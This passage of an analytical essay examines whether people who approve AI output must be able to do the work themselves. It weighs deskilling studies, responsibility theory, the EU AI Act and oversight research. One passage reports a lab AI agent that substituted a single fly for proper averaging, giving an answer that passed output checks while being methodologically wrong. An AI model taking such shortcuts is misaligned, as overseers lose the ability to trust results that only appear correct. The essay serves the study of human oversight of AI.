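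Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the change as "skill reallocation" in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study it discusses. They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and turn their attention to others. They consider this harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool fails. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors describe the study as hypothesis-generating and call for better trials.

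### A second study finds no lasting loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations at three Norwegian clinics. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study.

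The Norwegian study measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp they estimated at 5 millimetres or larger. With AI, the less experienced doctors' rate rose significantly, while the experienced doctors' rate hardly changed. Once the AI was gone, neither group's rate differed significantly from what it had been before the AI came.

| | Polish study | Norwegian study |
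|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| When they worked without AI | Before its introduction, then on days when it was off | Before using it, then after it was removed |
| What counted as a success | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Experienced doctors without AI | 28.4% before, 22.4% after | 28.3% before, 27.2% after |
| Less experienced doctors without AI | Not studied | 31.9% before, 36.3% after |

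The less experienced doctors' overall rate rose mostly because the three with the lowest rates at the start did only 56 of the group's 476 examinations in the last phase. Once the researchers allowed for who had done the examinations, the increase almost disappeared.

A study can also find no significant change because it is too small to detect one. Pedersen and colleagues planned 688 examinations per phase in each group, but the less experienced group fell well short of that in the last phase. These doctors were also still learning, and ordinary improvement between their first and last phases, which were about 17 months apart on average, could have hidden a loss.

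The experienced group's result is more informative. Their rate was 28.3% before using AI, and given the margin of error, their true rate afterwards could have been from about 23% to 31%. That just about rules out a lasting fall of six percentage points, the size of the Polish one, but not a fall of four.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of when the researchers tested the doctors. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If AI had made the Norwegians less attentive, the effect might have worn off. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and others in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. However, doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a decline caused by AI.

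The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have relied little on the AI. It didn't help them find more polyps, and Pedersen and colleagues think some may have been reluctant to use it effectively, which would have made them less likely to come to depend on it.

The choice of measure could matter too. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an earlier trial in which AI helped most in finding adenomas of 5 millimetres or less. If doctors had left these to the AI and become worse at spotting them, the decline would have appeared in the Polish measure but mostly not in the Norwegian one.

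The Polish doctors' situation is closer to that of most overseers, who keep using AI. But the evidence of a loss comes from one study, and its result has another plausible explanation. The study is a reason to measure whether experts who use AI get worse, but it is too early to assume that they do.

### Finding polyps and checking the AI

Neither study tested how well doctors judged the AI's output. An endoscopist who oversees such a system has to dismiss marks on harmless tissue, which only requires looking carefully at one place. She also has to notice polyps the system failed to mark, so she has to search the whole lining as if the AI weren't there. Both studies measured this second skill. A doctor who became worse at searching would therefore catch fewer of the polyps the AI missed, but she might still be as good at rejecting its false alarms.

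In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov warn that endoscopists may start looking for the AI's marks instead of for polyps, and so miss whatever the system doesn't mark. They also worry about sessile serrated lesions, which look quite different from ordinary adenomas and weren't counted in the Polish detection rate. In their reply, Budzyń and his co-authors agree that the loss could be greater for these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort.

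A more direct test would count the polyps that the AI missed and the doctor found, before and after months of use. Neither study reports this number.

The engineer's job is less like a search because the bonus is missing from the payroll program, whereas a polyp is on the screen even if nobody marks it. To notice the omission, she has to remember that the law requires the bonus, and she could remember that even if she read code inattentively. Whether her judgment lasts may therefore depend on whether it relies more on attention or on knowledge.

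### Hand skills and thinking skills

Research on airline pilots suggests that some skills last longer than others. According to Margondai and colleagues' summary of a 2014 study by Stephen Casner and others, automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but makes their minds wander more. It also makes them worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next.

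Manual skills may also fade. In their reply about colonoscopy, Budzyń and his co-authors cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that excessive automation has diminished these skills.

If Casner's result carried over to programming, an employer could easily test the wrong skill. After five years of reviewing, the engineer might still write code fluently, and the employer might conclude that she had lost nothing, even if she had stopped asking what a calculation leaves out. The reverse could also happen, as it did to the engineer who wrote *Stack Underflow*, who had forgotten how to build a tree in Java but could still explain how one should work.

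Of the abilities Casner tested, diagnosing failures is closest to an overseer's job. A pilot who suspects a faulty instrument is judging a machine's output, and if that ability fades sooner than the ability to fly, people may lose their judgment before the skill it came from. Experienced staff might then not be able to supervise AI for long after they stop doing the work. But this may apply less to the payroll engineer, who has until Friday and can look up the law, than to a pilot, who has to diagnose a failure within minutes while flying the aircraft.

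### Learning something new with AI

An experienced reviewer also has to learn about changes in the law or new programming tools. If she learns about them only through the AI system's work, her judgment could become outdated without fading, as Harry Collins's did when gravitational-wave physics advanced.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how well people learn this way. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. More than half had been programming for at least seven years. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic's summary of the experiment gives average scores of 50% for the group with the assistant and 67% for the others, a gap of 17 percentage points. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage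 points. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time.

This quiz comes closer to testing judgment than most because Shen and Tamkin chose questions on skills that people need to supervise AI. The questions covered skills such as diagnosing errors, working out what code does and understanding the ideas behind the library, and Shen and Tamkin chose not to test writing code. The gap between the groups was largest on the questions about errors and smallest on those about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them themselves. They had not planned this breakdown, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

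The experiment supports the view that people learn to judge work by doing it, at least in the first hour. It doesn't show that judgment fades, because nobody had knowledge of Trio to lose. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so the difference might shrink with more experience. People answering debugging questions usually know that something is wrong, whereas an overseer has to notice it herself.

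### Giving up sooner

People who have used AI can also do worse without it because they stop trying. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people 12 fraction problems to solve, either alone or with help from GPT-5. They then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Those who had used it solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone.

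That gap is probably too large, because the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed weak participants who worked alone, but not those who got their answers from the AI. In a second experiment, they instead selected people using a test taken before the AI was available, and the scores were 71% and 77%. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the gap was larger, at 76% to 89%.

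Adults are unlikely to forget fractions in a session of about 15 minutes. In the first experiment, people who had used the AI skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% for the others, so skipping accounts for about half of the gap. Their pay didn't depend on their answers, so they lost no money by skipping. In the second experiment, the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

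Liu and colleagues tested people on doing a task immediately after they lost access to the AI, and don't know how long the effect lasts. But the result could matter to an overseer, because careful checking also takes effort. If the engineer gets used to receiving answers in seconds, she may become unwilling to work through a payslip by hand, even though she still knows how.

AI can also leave people better at working without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took a supervised test without AI. Those who previously had access to an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average person to about the 61st percentile, and most of the gain remained a week later.

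How people use AI seems to matter. In Liu's second experiment, people who said they mainly asked the assistant for answers later solved 65% of the problems when working alone. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the assistant. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute alone, while those who hadn't solved 3.86. But participants in both studies chose how to use the AI, and people who find a task difficult may be more likely to ask for help, so it is hard to separate the effect of how they used it from differences between the people themselves.

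### What the results assume about judging

To apply any of these results to the payroll engineer, her employer has to make a further assumption.

| People studied | What the researchers tested | What the employer has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | Finding polyps without AI | Finding what is missing from code takes the same kind of attention |
| Airline pilots | Flying and diagnosing failures without automation | Reviewing code is like diagnosing a failure in flight |
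| Programmers new to Trio | Understanding and debugging code they had just learned about | Experts lose judgment for the same reasons that beginners fail to gain it |
| People solving fractions | Doing problems just after losing the AI | People who give up on doing a task also give up on checking it |

The third assumption is the most doubtful. Someone who never learned about bonuses won't look for them, but someone who has known about them for ten years won't necessarily forget. The last assumption is easier to believe, but an employer could deal with that problem by changing incentives, without asking anyone to write code.

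Some experiments test how well people judge an AI system's output. Sánchez reviews studies in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and one in which wrong advice misled even physicians trained in how AI works. These studies show that people defer to AI too much while they are using it. To show that their judgment had faded, researchers would have to test how well the same people find similar errors before and after a long period of use.

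### Whether reviewing is enough practice

If reviewing preserves judgment, the engineer can safely stop writing code. Two programmers in the Trio experiment came close to testing this. They had the AI write the code, then asked it questions until they understood it. They averaged 86% on the quiz, well above the average for people who wrote the code themselves. Four others who just pasted in the AI's code averaged 39%, and four who repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their work averaged 24%. Two people are far too few to show that questioning an AI works as well as coding, and they may have been unusually keen to learn.

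The result does fit other evidence. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the gains were concentrated among people who asked the assistant to explain things, and those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they could no longer use it. The fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study became more accurate with practice at checking, although some of the weaker ones may have dropped out. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of cancer diagnosis, distinguishes between learning from one's own experience and learning vicariously, and proposes that AI may be able to train people as well as help them.

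Supervising automation is a form of reviewing, and it evidently did not keep the pilots good at diagnosing failures, which is a reason for caution. Their wandering minds may explain this, because a person who watches a reliable system has little to do and may stop thinking about what it is doing.

Reliable AI also gives reviewers few errors to learn from. Suppose the engineer reviews five changes a week and one in 50 has a serious fault. She will review about five faulty changes a year, and if she misses half of the faults, she will notice only two or three. If the system improves until one change in 500 has a serious fault, she will review about one faulty change every two years. The payroll will be more accurate, but she will get almost no practice at finding faults.

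Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well people perform with and without it. In payroll, planted faults could be part of the engineer's normal reviews as well as a trainee's exercises. They would give the engineer practice at judging and show whether her judgment was getting worse.

It could also show whether she needs to write code. An employer with enough reviewers could randomly assign half of them to write one calculation a month while the others only reviewed, and test both groups on new planted faults at the start and a year later. If one group found 70% of the faults and the other 60%, a test with about 350 faults per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each group would need 18 reviewers with 20 faults each, or more reviewers if some are much better than others. At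 least half of the faults should be omissions, because a reviewer who has stopped thinking about what the program should do may still notice errors in the code that is there.

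## What responsibility for an AI's output requires of the person who approves it

Even a reviewer who does well on planted faults will sometimes approve faulty work. If the payroll engineer approves the program that leaves out the bonus, her employer may want to hold her responsible for the lost pay. That seems fair only if she could have noticed the omission and acted on it, so a theory of responsibility should help determine what skills an overseer needs.

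### Responding to reasons

Fischer and Ravizza (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, hold that people are responsible for an action when it comes from their own way of deciding and that way of deciding responds to reasons. To respond to reasons, a person must be able to recognise a strong reason for or against the action and to act on it.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) applies this theory to machines. It illustrates a failure of the second part with a man whose fear of open spaces stops him from going into the street to help somebody, although he knows he should. An engineer who sees that the bonus is missing but has no authority to stop Friday's release is in a similar position, although the obstacle is her job rather than a phobia. An engineer who has never heard of the bonus rule, and had no reason to look for it, fails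 the first part.

The theory concerns how a person decided as well as the result. Suppose the engineer recalculates 20 varied payslips by hand before she approves any change. That method would reveal most wrong sums, so it responds to most of the reasons she could have for rejecting a program, even if it misses this week's fault. An engineer who approves everything unread uses a method that responds to none of those reasons, but this doesn't excuse her. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out, someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin must accept being held accountable for the outcome.

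A method can also respond to only some kinds of reason. If the engineer always checks the arithmetic but cannot check the law, it seems fair to blame her for missing a wrong multiplier but less fair to blame her for missing the bonus.

### What the tracing condition asks

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven were writing mainly about autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that such weapons should remain under meaningful human control, but nobody had a detailed theory of what that meant. The two philosophers propose two necessary conditions for such control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts around it. The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system "understands or is in the position to understand" what it can do and the possible effects of using it. That person must also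 be in a position to understand that others may justifiably blame her for what the system does.

This wording doesn't mention the ability to do the system's work, or even require the person to judge each output correctly. The engineer might know that the AI system is good at arithmetic, that it tends to overlook rare cases, and that an employee could lose money as a result. She would then meet the condition, even if she failed to notice that this week's program leaves out the bonus. The words "in the position to understand" lower the requirement further, since they seem to cover an engineer who could have read the Labor Department's fact sheet but didn't.

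People can probably have this kind of understanding without being able to do the work. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon, including its range and accuracy, whether it can comply with the laws of war in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether staff could switch it off at once. A general could learn all of this without being able to write the software. The two philosophers doubt that commanders will manage it just because official procedures tell them to, so they suggest training commanders in what the weapons can and cannot do.

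The example of an image classifier shows where the ability to do the work might still help. The classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies without error, but it was relying on snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. Someone who could never build a classifier could discover this by testing it on a photograph of a husky in the snow. But they would have to think of that test, and people who have trained classifiers may be more likely to do so.

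Someone who can do the work may still not understand the AI system. *Position* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical senior engineer, Alice, who uses an AI assistant for code review. She can check its factual claims against the documentation, but she cannot check in the same way whether its habits of judgment come from expert programmers or from outdated practice. She knows what she would have done herself, but to learn what the system tends to get wrong, she needs to see its track record or test it herself.

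### An argument for requiring generative skill

Someone who thinks overseers must be able to do the work could still try to derive this from responsiveness to reasons:

1. It is fair to blame a person for approving a faulty output only if she could have recognised the reasons against approving it and acted on them.
2. The reasons against approving an output are its faults.
3. Only someone who could produce a good output can recognise those faults.
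4. Only someone who could produce a good output can act on them, because acting on them means supplying a better one.
5. So it is fair to blame a person for approving a faulty output only if she could have produced a good one.

The argument needs only one of premises 3 and 4, so a critic has to answer both or reject an earlier step.

The first premise is reasonable as a claim about blame, but legal liability sometimes requires less. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that strict liability requires only fairly simple causal control over events, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A company may therefore have to make up the missing pay even if nobody there could have noticed the fault, but it would still be unfair to blame the engineer.

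The second premise is too narrow. Being unable to tell whether a program is right is also a reason not to approve it. An engineer who knows no overtime law can recognise this reason and act on it by sending the program to someone who knows the law. If she approves the program anyway, it seems fair to blame her, even though she could not have found the fault.

The third premise is false as a general claim. Anyone who can multiply can tell when proposed factors of a number are wrong, even if she could never have factored the number herself. The premise may be true of certain faults, such as code that will be hard to change next year. If so, an employer should not blame a non-programmer for missing them unless she had some other warning.

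The fourth premise depends on what the overseer has to do about the fault.

### Which task needs which skill

The table applies the argument to the overseer's four tasks in the payroll example.

| Task | What the task involves | Skill needed | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting the program | Refusing approval after seeing $15.00 instead of $16.74 | Evaluative | The overseer |
| Locating the fault | Showing where the bonus should enter the calculation | Evaluative, and often some ability to do that part of the work | The overseer, or a clerk and a programmer together |
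| Repairing it | Stating or writing the correct rule | Generative, at least for the faulty part | The overseer or someone on call |
| Taking over | Writing a correct calculation by Friday | Generative, for the whole calculation | The overseer or someone on call who has access to the code |

The fourth premise does not hold when the approver rejects the output. An engineer who refuses to approve faulty output has acted on the fault, whether or not she could have written something better.

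The requirement that an approver be able to produce the output is more plausible for repair, because somebody has to know exactly which bonuses the payroll program should count. A payroll clerk could state that rule and leave the AI system to write the code. She can produce the part of the work that was faulty, though not the whole program. If the system keeps misapplying her rule, the company needs a programmer.

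Taking over from an AI means producing the output without it, so someone must be able to do that. That person need not be the overseer, because a colleague who can write the calculation in time would do just as well.

The job an employer gives an overseer determines what it can fairly expect of her. If it appointed her only to accept or reject programs, it can blame her for approving one that fails an obvious test, but not for being unable to fix the program.

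### A veto with no alternative

A defender of the generative requirement could object that the power to reject is worth little if nobody can supply an alternative. Suppose the old payroll program has stopped working and payday is Friday. The engineer rejects the AI system's version, but neither the system nor anyone at the company can write a better one. Her manager can underpay a few people by $1.74 or pay nobody. He will probably release the program, and she may well agree with him. If everyone knew this beforehand, she had little reason to check the program carefully.

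Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give this objection some support. They say that tracing requires people who can prevent bad outcomes and are motivated to do so, because it is meant to do more than identify someone to blame after an accident. An engineer who understands the fault but can't stop it from affecting people does not meet that requirement.

The alternative could also be to correct the payslips by hand. If the company has 500 employees and 2% of them receive a promised bonus that week, the program will get at most ten payslips wrong. A clerk who needs 15 minutes for each could correct them in two and a half hours. The engineer could approve the program on condition that somebody does this, and she wouldn't need to write any code. This works because the fault affects few people and she knows which ones. If the program misread everybody's hours, correcting 500 payslips would take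 the clerk 125 hours, or about three weeks.

The company could also keep a programmer on call, but it would have to plan for weeks when many overseers need her at once, because the same AI system may fail in all their programs together. Suppose 20 overseers share one programmer, and each needs a day of her time about once every 50 working days. She will be busy two days out of five on average. But if an update to the AI system introduces the same fault into all 20 programs in one week, the last overseer will wait about a month for help.

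Dividing the skill among several people can also leave nobody responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The tracing condition fails because no one person both understands the limits and knows that others will hold her accountable. In payroll, the AI system's developers might know that it often misses rare cases and expect customers to check for them, while the engineer expects the system to apply the law correctly. The company could avoid this by telling her about the system's known weaknesses before she agrees to approve its work.

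An overseer also has a duty to ask questions before she agrees to approve anything. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who normally defers to a collision-avoidance system in an emergency but can override it. Before flying, he should check, or have someone else check, that the aircraft will let him do what he may have to do. He can't inspect everything, so he relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, who may be responsible for an accident if they failed in their duties. An overseer could likewise ask who will write a payroll calculation if she rejects the AI system's version.

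### Superiors who cannot do their subordinates' jobs

Armed forces already hold people responsible for work they can't do themselves. A general may command pilots, surgeons and radar technicians without being able to do any of their jobs. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes military commanders criminally responsible for certain crimes by forces under their effective control. A commander is responsible only if she failed to control those forces properly and knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing the crimes or were about to. She must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power to prevent or stop the crimes or to have the authorities investigate them.

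This rule resembles the theory of responsiveness to reasons. "Should have known" concerns what the commander could recognise, and "within her power" concerns what she could do about it. Neither depends on whether she could do her subordinates' work. A commander who can't fly a helicopter can still read a report that its crew fired on prisoners, and she can ground the crew.

The comparison with military command has limits. People without technical training can usually recognise that shooting prisoners is a crime once they know the facts, but a commander who reads the full record of an army surgeon's operation may still not see that he made a mistake. The Rome Statute does not hold her responsible for that. The surgeon has professional training and is accountable for the operation himself. An AI system can't be punished or lose a licence, so an overseer who approves its work may be the only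 person nearby whom anyone can blame.

Military practice therefore supports holding people responsible for supervising work they can't do, but gives less support to holding them responsible for every technical error in it.

The "should have known" standard is still useful for payroll. If two employees complained in March that their overtime pay ignored a bonus, the engineer should have known by April to test for that error. If nobody had complained or told her that bonuses mattered, whether she should have known depends on what a person in her position ought to find out. Her employer's putting her name on the approval form doesn't by itself make it fair to blame her.

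### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act also lets people oversee work they could not do themselves. For high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants, Article 14 covers overseers' ability to understand the system, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. Under the European Commission's text, overseers must also be enabled to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Most of these duties fall on the provider, which must supply the system in a form that makes such oversight possible.

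Article 14 comes closest to requiring overseers to do the work themselves in its rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities from this requirement as disproportionate. Confirming that a face matches a photograph takes much the same ability as making the match, but each person has to compare only one photograph, whereas the system may have searched a million.

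Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers support as well as competence, training and authority. Recital 91 in the Act's preamble (reproduced on ai-act-law.eu) explains competence as "in particular an adequate level of AI literacy, training and authority" and does not mention skill at the task. The European Commission's text of Article 26 also leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources for oversight, so they could presumably keep someone who can do the work on call.

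The same article is somewhat relevant to the objection about empty vetoes. If an organisation has reason to think that using a system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities. The article does not make this duty depend on having a replacement.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text, Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The rules will generally cover systems already on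 the market by the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The amendments left the wording of both articles alone but relaxed a broader duty that already applies. Companies used to have to ensure that staff who worked with AI had enough AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support its development, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), strict obligations did not suit every organisation and were a particular burden on smaller ones. But from December 2027, the overseer of a recruitment system will need the "necessary competence", so her employer can't rely on the weaker duty alone.

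Some other countries' rules are less specific. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already require human involvement in AI-driven decisions, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025).

The European rules would probably not cover the payroll change, because the company is American and the AI system writes code instead of making decisions about employees. But an employer that copied the Act's approach could appoint an overseer who understood the AI system very well but knew nothing about overtime.

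### Domain expertise and the means to use it

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) recommend that organisations assign oversight only to people who have the time, training, authority and domain expertise to make it meaningful. They think effective oversight requires knowing the system, observing what it does, controlling its behaviour, and intervening in time when it fails. In their view, the companies that build AI agents concentrate on intervention, even though a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it.

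Passi and Singh's main evidence comes from a biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. One task required an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to calculate averages for each fly and then average across the flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range and would have passed a check of the output. Passi and Singh call the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The researchers found the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

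An overseer needs domain expertise to know that this shortcut matters, but she may not need to be able to do the analysis. Someone could learn the rule "average each fly first" in a minute and then look for that step in the agent's records.

The laboratory's lead researcher described another fault that would be harder for an outsider to find. Some programming languages number the first item in a list 0 and others number it 1. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label can shift by one frame of video. The program runs without errors and the graph still looks plausible. A person who has made this mistake in her own code would probably know to look for it, though a colleague could also warn someone who hasn't made it.

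Even an expert needs time to check an AI's output. Passi and Singh describe a system of five AI agents that exchanged 90 messages to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart from east to west. The messages ran to 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. An employer who allows five minutes for such a task has effectively decided that the overseer won't check how the agents reached their answer.

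Passi and Singh warn that overseers without time and authority become "moral crumple zones", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people who absorb the blame for failures that others shaped. They want the companies that build AI agents and the organisations that use them to share responsibility for oversight. They also recommend that organisations specify who can halt an agent, inspect its records, demand that it repeat the work, or challenge a result before anyone relies on it. This fits the theory of responsiveness to reasons well, because it gives overseers the means both to recognise a fault and to act on it. But it is only a recommendation from a study of scientific work, and Passi and Singh do not measure whether overseers with these advantages catch more errors.

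### Knowing the limits of one's own judgment

If other people can supply the missing skill, an overseer's most important ability may be knowing when she needs their help. Suppose an AI system makes 100 changes to payroll programs, and ten are faulty. One reviewer finds eight of the faulty changes but never asks for help, so two go live. A second reviewer finds only five, but she also recognises that she can't judge 20 others, which include four of the remaining faulty changes. She sends them to a specialist, who finds those four, so only one faulty change goes live.

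The second reviewer is worse at judging programs, but she is the safer overseer if the specialist has time for 20 referrals, because she knows which programs to refer. If she had picked 20 at random from the 95 she hadn't rejected, they would have included about one of the five remaining faulty programs, and the other four or so would have gone live.

It is fairer to hold someone responsible for approving an AI's output if she can recognise when a question is beyond her. Nobody can recognise every fault, but when she knows a question is beyond her, she has a reason to refer it to someone else, and she can do that without being able to answer it.

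People don't reliably recognize their own limits, though. The programmers who judged AI-written assertions were about as confident when the assertions were wrong as when they were correct. Errors of omission are especially difficult, because a program that leaves out the bonus gives the engineer no reason to feel unqualified to judge it.

The engineer may do better to ask which subjects she doesn't know than to look for individual faults. Even if she doesn't know that bonuses can affect overtime pay, she may know that she has never studied overtime law. Before approving the change, she could list every legal term in the program and mark the ones whose definitions she can't vouch for. She would then send "regular rate" to someone who knows the law, even if she didn't suspect an error. This fails if she wrongly believes she knows what the term means, so the employer might require a legal check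 of certain terms however confident the reviewer is.

Knowing one's limits can't entirely replace skill at evaluating work. A reviewer who understood nothing could honestly refer all 100 changes to a specialist, who would then be the real overseer. Somebody in the organisation has to be able to judge the work, and the reviewer has to know enough to settle some cases herself.

An employer could measure this ability by letting reviewers in the tests with planted faults refer a change to a specialist, as well as approve or reject it. The employer would count how many faulty changes each reviewer approved and how many good ones she referred unnecessarily. It could then limit her authority to the kinds of change she judges well or reliably refers.
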